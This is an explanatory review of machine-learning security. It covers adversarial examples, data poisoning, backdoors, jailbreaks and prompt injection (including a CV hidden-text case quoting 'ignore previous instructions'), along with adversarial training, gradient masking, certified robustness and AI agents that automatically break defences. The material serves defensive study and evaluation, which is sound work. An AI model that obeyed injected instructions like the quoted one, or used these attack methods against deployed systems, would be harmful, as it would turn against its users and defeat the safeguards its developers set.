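# Can machine-learning systems be made fully secure, and what should policy demand if they cannot?

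## What does it mean for a machine-learning system to be secure?

Machine-learning security, also called adversarial machine learning, is the study of how people attack computer systems that learn from data, and of how to stop them. Spam filters were an early target, and in 2004 researchers showed that a sender could craft messages to get past the simple statistical filters of the time. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective method for fooling neural networks, the kind of model behind most of today's AI. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject between 2021 and mid-2024. Their report, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, is a taxonomy for NIST, the US standards agency, meant to give the field a common vocabulary.

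A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. The developer trains the model by collecting examples and running an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the function's output fits the examples. A spam filter trains on emails that people have marked as spam or not spam. It is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, first trains on a huge body of text, much of it from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The developer then trains it further on sample answers and human ratings, partly so that it refuses certain requests. Once a model is trained, it is deployed, which means people send it new inputs while its weights usually stay fixed.

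An attacker can target the data, the model, or the machines and software around them. Web-scale data is exposed because no single party controls it. Some datasets are only lists of links, and anyone who buys a domain on the list can change what the next model learns from. The model is exposed to anyone who can send it an input. Both depend on ordinary computing systems, such as the servers that store the weights, code libraries and staff accounts. An agent, which is a language model with tools such as a browser or an email account, also exposes everything those tools can reach. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the hosting platform to traditional cybersecurity. That is sensible for a taxonomy, but the distinction matters little to an owner whose weights have been stolen.

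### Secure against whom?

A claim of security needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they want, what they can see and change, and what resources they have. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence itself. They argue that without one, a claim of security is often either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the stored weights, which image classifiers are not designed to withstand.

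The NIST taxonomy gives a fixed set of options for each part of a threat model. The attacker acts during training or deployment. Their goal is to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong results, or get private information. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting the model's help with something its owner has tried to block. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model itself, the inputs, or documents that the model will read. They may know everything about the system (a white-box attack), almost nothing (black-box), or something in between.

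The practice of assuming that an attacker knows everything about a system, even what its owner keeps secret, comes from cryptography. Kerckhoffs's principle of 1883 holds that a cipher should stay safe even if the enemy knows everything but the key. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender a few secrets, as long as the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. A password meets both conditions, but a large model's weights fall far short of the first, because a new training run can cost millions of dollars and the stolen copy keeps working.

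### The main attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers have made an image classifier misread a road sign by putting black and white stickers on it. Criminals tend to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples for which a commercial phishing-page detector had given uncertain results. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in academic papers.

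Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Gmail's spam filter kept learning from incoming mail, so attackers sent millions of emails meant to mistrain it so that other malicious messages would get through.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a secret trigger is present. In a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into the category they had chosen. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data in this way, or a supplier can tamper with a model before shipping it. Ordinary testing tends to miss backdoors because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

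Model extraction means copying a model's abilities or parameters by querying it. A rival might send many questions to a paid service and train its own model on the replies. The result is usually an imitation, though one team recovered the internal width of commercial language models and essentially the weights of one layer. In weight theft, an intruder or a dishonest employee copies the file of weights directly. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by training it not to refuse requests.

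Training data can leak too, because neural networks memorise some of it. Researchers have extracted fragments of New York Times articles by giving a language model a single sentence and letting it continue. In a membership inference attack, the attacker learns only whether a given record was in the training set. If the training set came from a study of patients with a rare disease, this reveals that the person has the disease.

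A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer forbids. In one published attack, the user draws the forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot answers a request it would refuse if the word were typed normally. A universal jailbreak is reusable and works on most harmful requests in a domain.

Prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in content a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that turn it against its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the case of a recruiter who asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate has put invisible text in theirs, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker; here the user is the victim. (Usage varies.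 Vassilev and colleagues also count some attacks by the user as prompt injection, and call the CV kind indirect.)

### Robustness, written down

For adversarial examples there is an exact definition. Take a classifier f, an input x and its correct label y. The classifier is robust at x if

f(x + d) = y for every change d in an allowed set S.

In much of the research on images, S contains every change that moves each colour value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. People hardly notice such a change, but the set is vast even for a tiny picture. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and with 17 options for each, the number of permitted variants has about 3,780 digits.

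Nobody can check every possible input, and random sampling does not help much. If a system fails one time in a billion, an example Carlini and colleagues give, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure. Attackers search for failures instead of sampling at random, and evaluators have to do the same. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs a model still gets right under the strongest attack tried within a stated limit on changes to the input. A better attack might have succeeded where those tried failed, so the figure can overstate the model's true robustness on those inputs but never understate it. Certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters the model's answer on a given input.

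Mathematics does not determine which changes S should include. Researchers often choose small changes because they are easy to define and leave the correct label unchanged. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that the rules for what an attacker may do should come from a realistic case. In some cases the change must be imperceptible. In others the attacker may change anything as long as the content survives. Someone who writes malware, for example, needs the program to keep doing its damage but does not care whether it looks different. A certificate for changes of 8 steps does not cover a blurred screenshot. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this limit of small-change robustness but defend it as a minimum, since a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

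The definition does not fit language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that there is no harmless original prompt that a jailbreak must resemble. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so researchers almost always let S include any text. The correct answer, y, becomes "anything that is not harmful", which nobody knows how to write as a formula.

### Three standards of security

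Cryptography sets the strictest standard. A designer states an assumption, such as that nobody can factor certain enormous numbers in a feasible time, and proves that anyone who could break the scheme could also do what was assumed to be infeasible. The proof then covers every attacker with bounded computing power, including those using methods nobody has yet imagined, apart from a negligible chance of a lucky guess. (Vassilev and colleagues call this "information-theoretic" security, but cryptographers usually keep that term for schemes that withstand unlimited computing power, which most everyday encryption would not.) Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) write in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that provable defences in computer systems also rest on an assumption, in their case that the attacker cannot tamper with a particular component. They write that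 it is unclear what the assumption could be for AI agents.

Ordinary software seldom comes with such proofs, but its flaws can be repaired. In SQL injection, a classic attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form and the database runs them. The cure is to send commands and user data to the database separately, so that it cannot treat anything in the form as a command. David C notes that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. Getting there took a decade of breaches, but the flaw was in an identifiable place in the code, and fixing it there blocked the attack for every possible input.

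A learned model has no such place to put a patch. On prompt injection, David C argues that a language model does not distinguish instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token. A developer can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. Developers can also train the model against known attacks, but a fix for one input may not carry over to the next, and defences that stopped earlier attacks have repeatedly failed against new ones. Christodorescu and colleagues stress that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee. If a model correctly refuses 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes a hundred has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and a real attacker also learns from each failure.

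There is also no exact specification for a repair to meet. "Harmful" has no formal definition, so researchers commonly ask another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, a practice Rando and colleagues call circular. They also point out that a user can break a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, which counts against the more hopeful view that jailbreaks should be the easier problem because some outputs, such as instructions for making explosives, should never appear in any context.

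*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) rightly notes that conventional systems also have non-deterministic bugs and large code bases that are hard to interpret. Nobody can read all the code in a modern web browser, for example. But when programmers find a bug in one, they can usually say what the code should have done and change the line responsible. Learned models have no equivalent step, and adding more testers does not provide one.

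### Three senses of "fully secure"

A machine-learning system can be called secure if it withstands every attack, whatever method or resources the attacker uses. A single successful attack shows that a system is not secure in this sense. Impossibility results are about this kind of security. For example, *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no set of guardrails (rules, filters or classifiers that block forbidden inputs, outputs or actions) stops every adversarial prompt. Such a result does not show how hard the remaining attacks are to find.

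"Secure" can also mean secure against a stated class of attacks. A robustness certificate is a claim of this kind, with S as the class. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, sets a much looser standard of the same kind. It asks developers to deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Several leading models did not meet it. The certificate is stronger because it covers every change in its class, including those nobody has tried, whereas a test on known jailbreaks covers only the ones on its list. In both cases, an attacker can still use methods outside the class.

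A system can also be called secure if it withstands attackers with a stated budget of time, money, skill or queries. Safes are rated this way, by how many minutes they should hold out against particular tools. The weakness of this definition is that attacks need fewer resources over time, and one published shortcut can cut a month's work to an afternoon.

Much of the argument about AI security arises because people use one sense of "secure" to answer a claim made in another. The table lists some common claims and the sense that applies to each.

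| Claim | Sense of "secure" it needs |
|---|---|
| No defence can stop all jailbreaks | Every attack |
| A new attack breaks this defence | A stated class: the attack must respect the limits that the defence's authors declared |
| No small change to this image alters the model's answer | A stated class, with a proof |
| Testers found no universal jailbreak in the hours they had | A stated budget |
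| The weights are safe from criminals but perhaps not from a foreign state | A stated budget |
| Even a fooled agent cannot send the files out | A stated class of consequences, on the assumption that the software around the model holds |
| The law requires this system to be secure | None, until a legislator or regulator names a class or a budget |

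## Why have defences against adversarial examples kept failing?

Image classifiers are the longest-running test of whether learned models can be made robust. Since 2013, thousands of papers have attacked and defended them, mostly under rules that favour the defender by letting the attacker change each colour value only slightly. The usual test is CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks. The best classifiers get 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of defended and undefended models. When an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, the best model on the main public leaderboard gets about 74% right, and an undefended model gets none right.

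### Many small changes add up

A toy classifier shows how such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it takes the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture, scaled to run from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and adds up the results. It labels the picture "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" otherwise.

The attacker may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031. One change of that size moves the total by only 0.0003. But to turn a cat into a dog, the attacker can lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the total the same way, and it falls by

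3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

A picture that scored a comfortable 0.5 now scores −0.46, and the classifier answers "dog". Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Their typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The aligned change is about 55 times as strong as a typical random one. A random change achieves even a tenth of the aligned effect less than once in ten million tries, so a classifier can handle camera noise well and still fail under attack. The ratio grows with picture size, reaching about 388 at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photographs.

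A neural network's output often changes roughly linearly when its input changes slightly, even though the network as a whole is not linear. The attacker uses the gradient in place of fixed weights. The gradient is a list with one number for each colour value in the picture, giving how fast the model's error would rise if that value rose slightly. Developers already compute gradients to adjust the model's weights during training, and an attacker uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the picture while leaving the weights fixed.

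The simplest gradient attack, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014, takes a single step. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one, because it changes as the picture changes. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical version, which starts from a random permitted change, takes ten steps of 2/255, and after each step trims any colour value that has moved by more than 8/255 back to that limit.

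### Training on attacks

The most successful defence turns these attacks into training data. Goodfellow's group tried this early on, and in 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave adversarial training its standard form, as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over d in S of L(f_w(x + d), y) ]

w is the model's weights, x is a training picture, y is its correct label and S is the set of permitted changes. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's search for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The minimum represents the developer's search for weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible on average.

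In practice the developer takes a batch of pictures, attacks each one using the current weights, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the attacked pictures. The next batch needs fresh attacks, because the old ones targeted a model that no longer exists. Nobody solves the inner problem exactly. Ten steps find a bad change, which may not be the worst one, so adversarial training comes with no certificate. (Other methods, such as randomized smoothing, do provide one.)

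Adversarial training gives some protection. On RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, the adversarially trained model by Madry and colleagues correctly classifies 44.04% of attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0% for a model trained normally.

Adversarial training also needs far more computation and data than regular training. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as a regular one. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and the current leading model trained on an additional 300 million synthetic ones.

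Defences also reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures, and some theorists argue that this loss is partly unavoidable. Papers on robustness seldom report it, so Bunzel compared 184 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended models did worse by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 8.5 on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. On CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 categories, the loss was 17.5 points, or 14.0 counting only exact matches of design. The best recent models lose less. The leading defended model on CIFAR-10 gets 93.68% of clean pictures right, compared with 94.78% for RobustBench's undefended model, but this understates the loss because the undefended model is smaller and had none of the extra data.

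Whether a defence is worth the loss of ordinary accuracy depends on how often attacks come. Bunzel's defended CIFAR-10 models average 53.4% accuracy under attack, but lose 7.6 points of ordinary accuracy. If an undefended model gets every attacked picture wrong, and all mistakes are equally harmful, the defence reduces total mistakes only when more than about one input in eight is an attack. Few systems are attacked nearly that often. However, a successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, and for a malware filter it probably does.

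### Defences that only looked strong

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation. They proposed cleaning up a picture before classifying it, adding randomness, or detecting and rejecting adversarial inputs. Their tests often gave excellent results, but in many cases this was because of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without making the model any more robust.

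Suppose the owner of the toy classifier first rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 4 steps. Rounding usually erases a tiny change to the input, so the gradient is zero for every colour value, and an attack that follows the gradient fails. The owner sees it fail and reports that the classifier is robust. But a change of 8 steps passes through the rounding intact, so the aligned change still moves the total by 0.96. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when computing the gradient, and the attack works as before.

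*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common the problem was. It examined all nine defences due to appear at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model but offered no proof. Seven relied on masking, which the paper calls "obfuscated gradients". New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's own paper had set for attackers. The other two defences both used adversarial training. The results came out in February, before the conference took place.

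The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes several forms of gradient masking. A defence may shatter the gradient, as rounding does, so that it is missing or wrong. It may randomise the model or the input, so that the gradient differs at each attempt. It may also run the input through so many repeated computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows extremely large. Attackers can get around each of these, for example by averaging over many attempts to overcome randomness.

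After 2018, researchers proposing new defences were expected to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Many did, but it did not help much. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences whose authors had attempted adaptive evaluations, and got past all 13. No single attack strategy would have been enough for all of them. The 13 were chosen to illustrate a range of strategies, so the result is weak evidence about defences in general. The 2018 audit, by contrast, covered every defence of its kind at one conference, so seven out of nine is a real failure rate for that year.

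One of the 13 defences shows how much measured robustness depends on the attack used. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero, which makes the output change abruptly as the input changes. RobustBench's standard attack leaves one model with this defence at 18.50% robust accuracy, and a longer search lowers that to 7.40%. On a different model with the same defence, an attack tailored to the defence left 0.16%.

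Researchers have tried to detect masking with a checklist of five warning signs. One is that attacks that only query the model work better than attacks that use its internals, which should not happen if the latter are well designed. The checklist is useful, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass it and still appear strong because of masking.

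Defences have kept failing partly because the people who design them also design the tests. They have more reason to make a defence good than to spend months trying to break it, and a failed attack gives the same result whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. Audits of language-model defences have since found the same problem.

### The record in 2026

RobustBench was set up so that some of the testing is done by people other than a defence's own authors. Its maintainers run every model through AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. They restrict which kinds of defence may enter, because a fixed attack is reliable only against some kinds, and they invite outsiders to submit better attacks. They write that after more than 3,000 papers on the subject, it was still unclear which approaches worked.

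The table gives the best CIFAR-10 model that RobustBench lists for selected years, by the best known attack on each.

| Year of publication | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.0% | 94.78% |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

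This progress is real, but it has slowed. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) reported that the 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues was still in first place. Bunzel notes that the newest model on the whole leaderboard dates from 2024. Researchers may have hit a limit or moved on to language models, and we can't tell which from the leaderboard.

A 2024 method called MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to the leading model, ranks second. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would be the record, but 73.10% under an attack that accounts for the added step, slightly less than the leading model scores without it. Six years after the first audit, a standard attack could therefore still overstate a defence's robustness by about two points, though such errors are now smaller. Further down the list, two defences from leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 score below 0.3%.

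On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4 steps, the top entry gets 62.12% under attack and 78.80% on clean pictures. It too uses MeanSparse, and Bunzel's figure comes from plain AutoAttack, so the true number may be lower. Scale helps, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported about 71% under attack for a much larger model, not on the leaderboard, that was trained on a huge collection of web pictures.

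Would still more scale finish the job? Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out for CIFAR-10. They trained models of 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones it reads

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the fit supplies the other values. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero. E does not shrink, and it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting there would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. That is hundreds of millions of times the computing behind their own record, and a curve extended that far is a guess about present methods more than a law. A better algorithm could change it.

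The team then estimated how accurate people would be on the same test. Attacks had succeeded against the team's best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three team members looked at the attacked versions of those pictures and, on average, named the original category for about 64% of them. The team assumed, without testing, that people would also be right wherever the model was. On that assumption, human accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%.

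By the team's criteria, 727 of the 2,629 pictures were invalid because they no longer matched their labels. In some, no object was clear, and in others the attack had produced a recognisable picture of the wrong thing. This undercuts the usual assumption that a change of 8 steps doesn't change the correct label, at least for attacks that use tiny pictures against models that are already fairly robust. It also means no classifier should be expected to score 100%.

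Invalid pictures do not explain the gap between the model and people. Dropping them raises the model's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap is about 17 points either way. However, the comparison favours people, because the attacks targeted the model and nobody searched for changes that would fool the three volunteers.

A model may also resist small changes and still classify pictures differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each classifier matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched a participant's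 choices about 86% of the time.

The first result is less damning than it sounds, because the four models' agreement with people had to average 50%. When two models give opposite answers and a person must pick one, exactly one model agrees with the person. The useful finding is that no model did clearly better than the others. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. An attacker who can make new pictures, rather than only slightly altering existing ones, can exploit that difference.

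### Breaking defences automatically

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own careful analysis. They were right about fixed attack programs such as AutoAttack, but their conclusion does not necessarily apply to an AI agent that can read a defence's code and write an attack to suit it.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could break defences of image classifiers. They searched 612,495 papers and narrowed the results down to 211 suitably varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours' effort, which suggests that outsiders will struggle to check published claims. To the 51 implementations that worked, they added 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent received the code and 1,000 pictures, and succeeded if it cut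 the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

In the March 2025 version, the best agent on the real code broke 11 of the 51 defences. Most of its failures had little to do with attacking, since it could not get 20 of the models to run in the required form and could not produce a usable gradient for another nine. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of a popular software library. An attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

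By July 2025, Carlini and colleagues reported that their agents together could break 37% of the real defences and 87% of the simplified ones. The best single model mentioned, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones. The obstacles were largely in coding, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so these figures are better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of what agents can do in late 2026.

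Agents can also devise new attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly proposed an attack algorithm, tested it under a fixed computing budget and built on the results, with no human involved. The attacker had full access to the target, a language model. On harmful requests that the agents had not seen, their algorithms succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with at most 50% for more than 30 existing methods. Few of the ideas were truly new, but that is not very reassuring, because the audits of 2018 and 2020 also relied largely on known techniques, applied with care.

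Attacking a defence no longer requires an expert with weeks to spare. This helps attackers, but it also makes it easier for defenders to check whether a new idea works before publishing it.

### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a good test of whether models become robust simply by getting better at their tasks. The best programs play far above any human, and they learned by playing against an opponent. The rules define exactly what counts as a legal move and a win, so the test avoids the difficulty of defining a harmful answer or an imperceptible change.

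*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, a program that many professionals use for practice and analysis. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and this adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, without playing strong Go itself. In its best-known method, the cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not respond until it is too late to save the ring. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited this weakness before.

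The flaw was now known and easy to describe, so it looked like a good candidate for repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training the program on positions that people had constructed to show the attack, training attacker and defender against each other in repeated rounds, and replacing the network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against the repaired program.

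Most of the new adversaries' reliable attacks were further variants of the cyclic attack, which the defenders had been training their programs against. Any decent human player can recognise that attack in a new position once it has been explained. The programs had learned to handle the examples they were shown, but still lost to others of the same kind.

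## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

The researchers who tried to repair KataGo could train it only on attacks they already knew how to produce. A proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within a stated limit. For pictures, this is usually a limit on the size of the change. It can apply to each colour value separately, like the 8 steps out of 255 in most CIFAR-10 tests, or to the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1.0 lets an attacker change one value by the full 255 steps, 100 values by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 8 steps each.

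### A vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one whose answers can come with a guarantee. Others had proposed the technique, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the largest guarantee it can give. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every value, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s.
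2. Run the classifier on each copy and take the most common answer.
3. From the count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that a fresh noisy copy would get that answer.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer for every change shorter than R = s × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its centre. If s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then R is about 1.16.

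The formula comes from the worst case. When an attacker changes the picture, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The correct share of the vote falls most when a flat boundary, perpendicular to the shift, separates correct answers from wrong ones. If 99% of the cloud is on the correct side, this boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, so the centre has to move that far before half the copies are on the wrong side.

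Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by the same amount moves it a distance of √3,072, or about 55.4, times that amount. A radius of 1.16 therefore covers every change of up to about 5.4 steps per value, but not every change of up to 8 steps, which can reach a distance of 1.74. Certifying 8 steps with the same noise would require a p of at least 0.99975. More noise would raise R for a given p, but it also obscures the picture, so the classifier gets more of the copies wrong and p falls.

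The theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size, but certification takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each picture, which took 110 seconds on ImageNet, and the guarantee still had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Answering without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can cause abstentions by pushing the vote towards a tie. The certificate rules out a wrong answer within R, but a malware filter that abstains still has to allow or block the file.

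### Proofs about the network itself

Smoothing's guarantee covers only the vote, not the underlying network. Verification programs try to prove that the network itself is robust. They mostly handle networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If you know which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off.

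Checking every network of this kind exactly is NP-hard. A benchmark in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows why by turning 3-SAT puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true or false for each letter meets them all. The network receives a number between 0 and 1 for each letter. Half of it computes whether the conditions hold, and the other half rejects any input with a number that is not exactly 0 or 1. The first half's output can reach 1 on an accepted input only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and no known method does so in time that grows only as a fixed power of the puzzle's size. This is the worst case, and many real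 networks are easier to check.

Verifiers avoid most of the combinations by calculating bounds. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of each colour value and calculates the range of each unit, layer by layer. If the right category's lowest possible score is above every rival's highest, the proof is complete. Often the ranges are too wide because the method ignores how units vary together. If two units both equal x, and x lies between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but the method only puts it between −1 and 1. Better methods bound each unit with sloping lines. If that fails too, the verifier picks a unit, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, and calculates tighter bounds for each.

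α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, works this way. In the main track it settled 3,164 queries, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. In 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, exact methods had not got beyond networks of about 100,000 units. The 2026 benchmarks include an image network with 138 million weights, although some of the queries about it let only one pixel change. Transformers, the kind of network behind language models, are harder. The two in the competition have two and three layers, classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and face changes of a single step.

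Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or as missing its counterexample. The runner-up, which its developers call "vibe-coded" (written by an AI at their request), gave none. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that can be checked separately.

### Networks that cannot change quickly

A developer can also limit a network's sensitivity in advance. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review ten years of work on this. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. The constants of successive layers multiply, so if every layer has a constant of 1, the whole network's is at most 1. The certified radius is then

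R = (top score − second score) / (L × √2).

With L = 1, a lead of 0.2 certifies a distance of 0.141, or about 36/255, a standard test distance. The calculation takes one run of the network and no random sampling. For an ordinary network, the formula certifies almost no distance, because multiplying the layers' constants gives a huge L. The attention layers in transformers have no finite L, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of other image networks.

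### How much accuracy is left

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right and for which the proof succeeds. The table gives some of the strongest recent results for each method. The first two rows, from Ladner and colleagues, use certified training, in which the developer trains the network to keep its interval bounds tight and then runs an exact verifier. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks with L = 1 and up to 2 billion weights. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) uses smoothing, with an image generator that cleans up each noisy copy before classification. The smoothing theorem still holds because the generator counts as part of the classifier.

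| Pictures | Permitted change | Method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps per value | Certified training | 66.04% | 83.54% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps per value | Certified training | 35.49% | 57.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.14 | Network with L = 1 | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.42 | Network with L = 1 | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| ImageNet | Distance 0.14 | Network with L = 1 | 41.2% | 57.0% |
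| ImageNet | Distance 1.0 | Network with L = 1 | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | Distance 1.0 | Smoothing | 64% | 79% |
| ImageNet | Distance 3.0 | Smoothing | 29% | 68% |

Smoothing has improved a great deal on ImageNet since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of pictures at distance 1.0, with 57% accuracy on clean pictures. But the newer figures come from only 100 test pictures, so they could easily be off by nine points.

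Most of the higher percentages in the table are for very small changes. If an attacker spreads a distance of 0.14 evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, each colour value moves by about two-thirds of one step. A distance of 1.0 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture moves each value by about the same amount.

At 8 steps per value, the verified 35.49% is less than half of the 73.71% that the best adversarially trained model scores in attack tests. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.34% of the pictures, so unlimited computing could raise the figure to 36.83% at most. The network itself is weak, because training that makes a network easy to verify also makes it worse at classifying. Nobody can verify the stronger model at that scale, so its true robustness may be lower than 73.71%.

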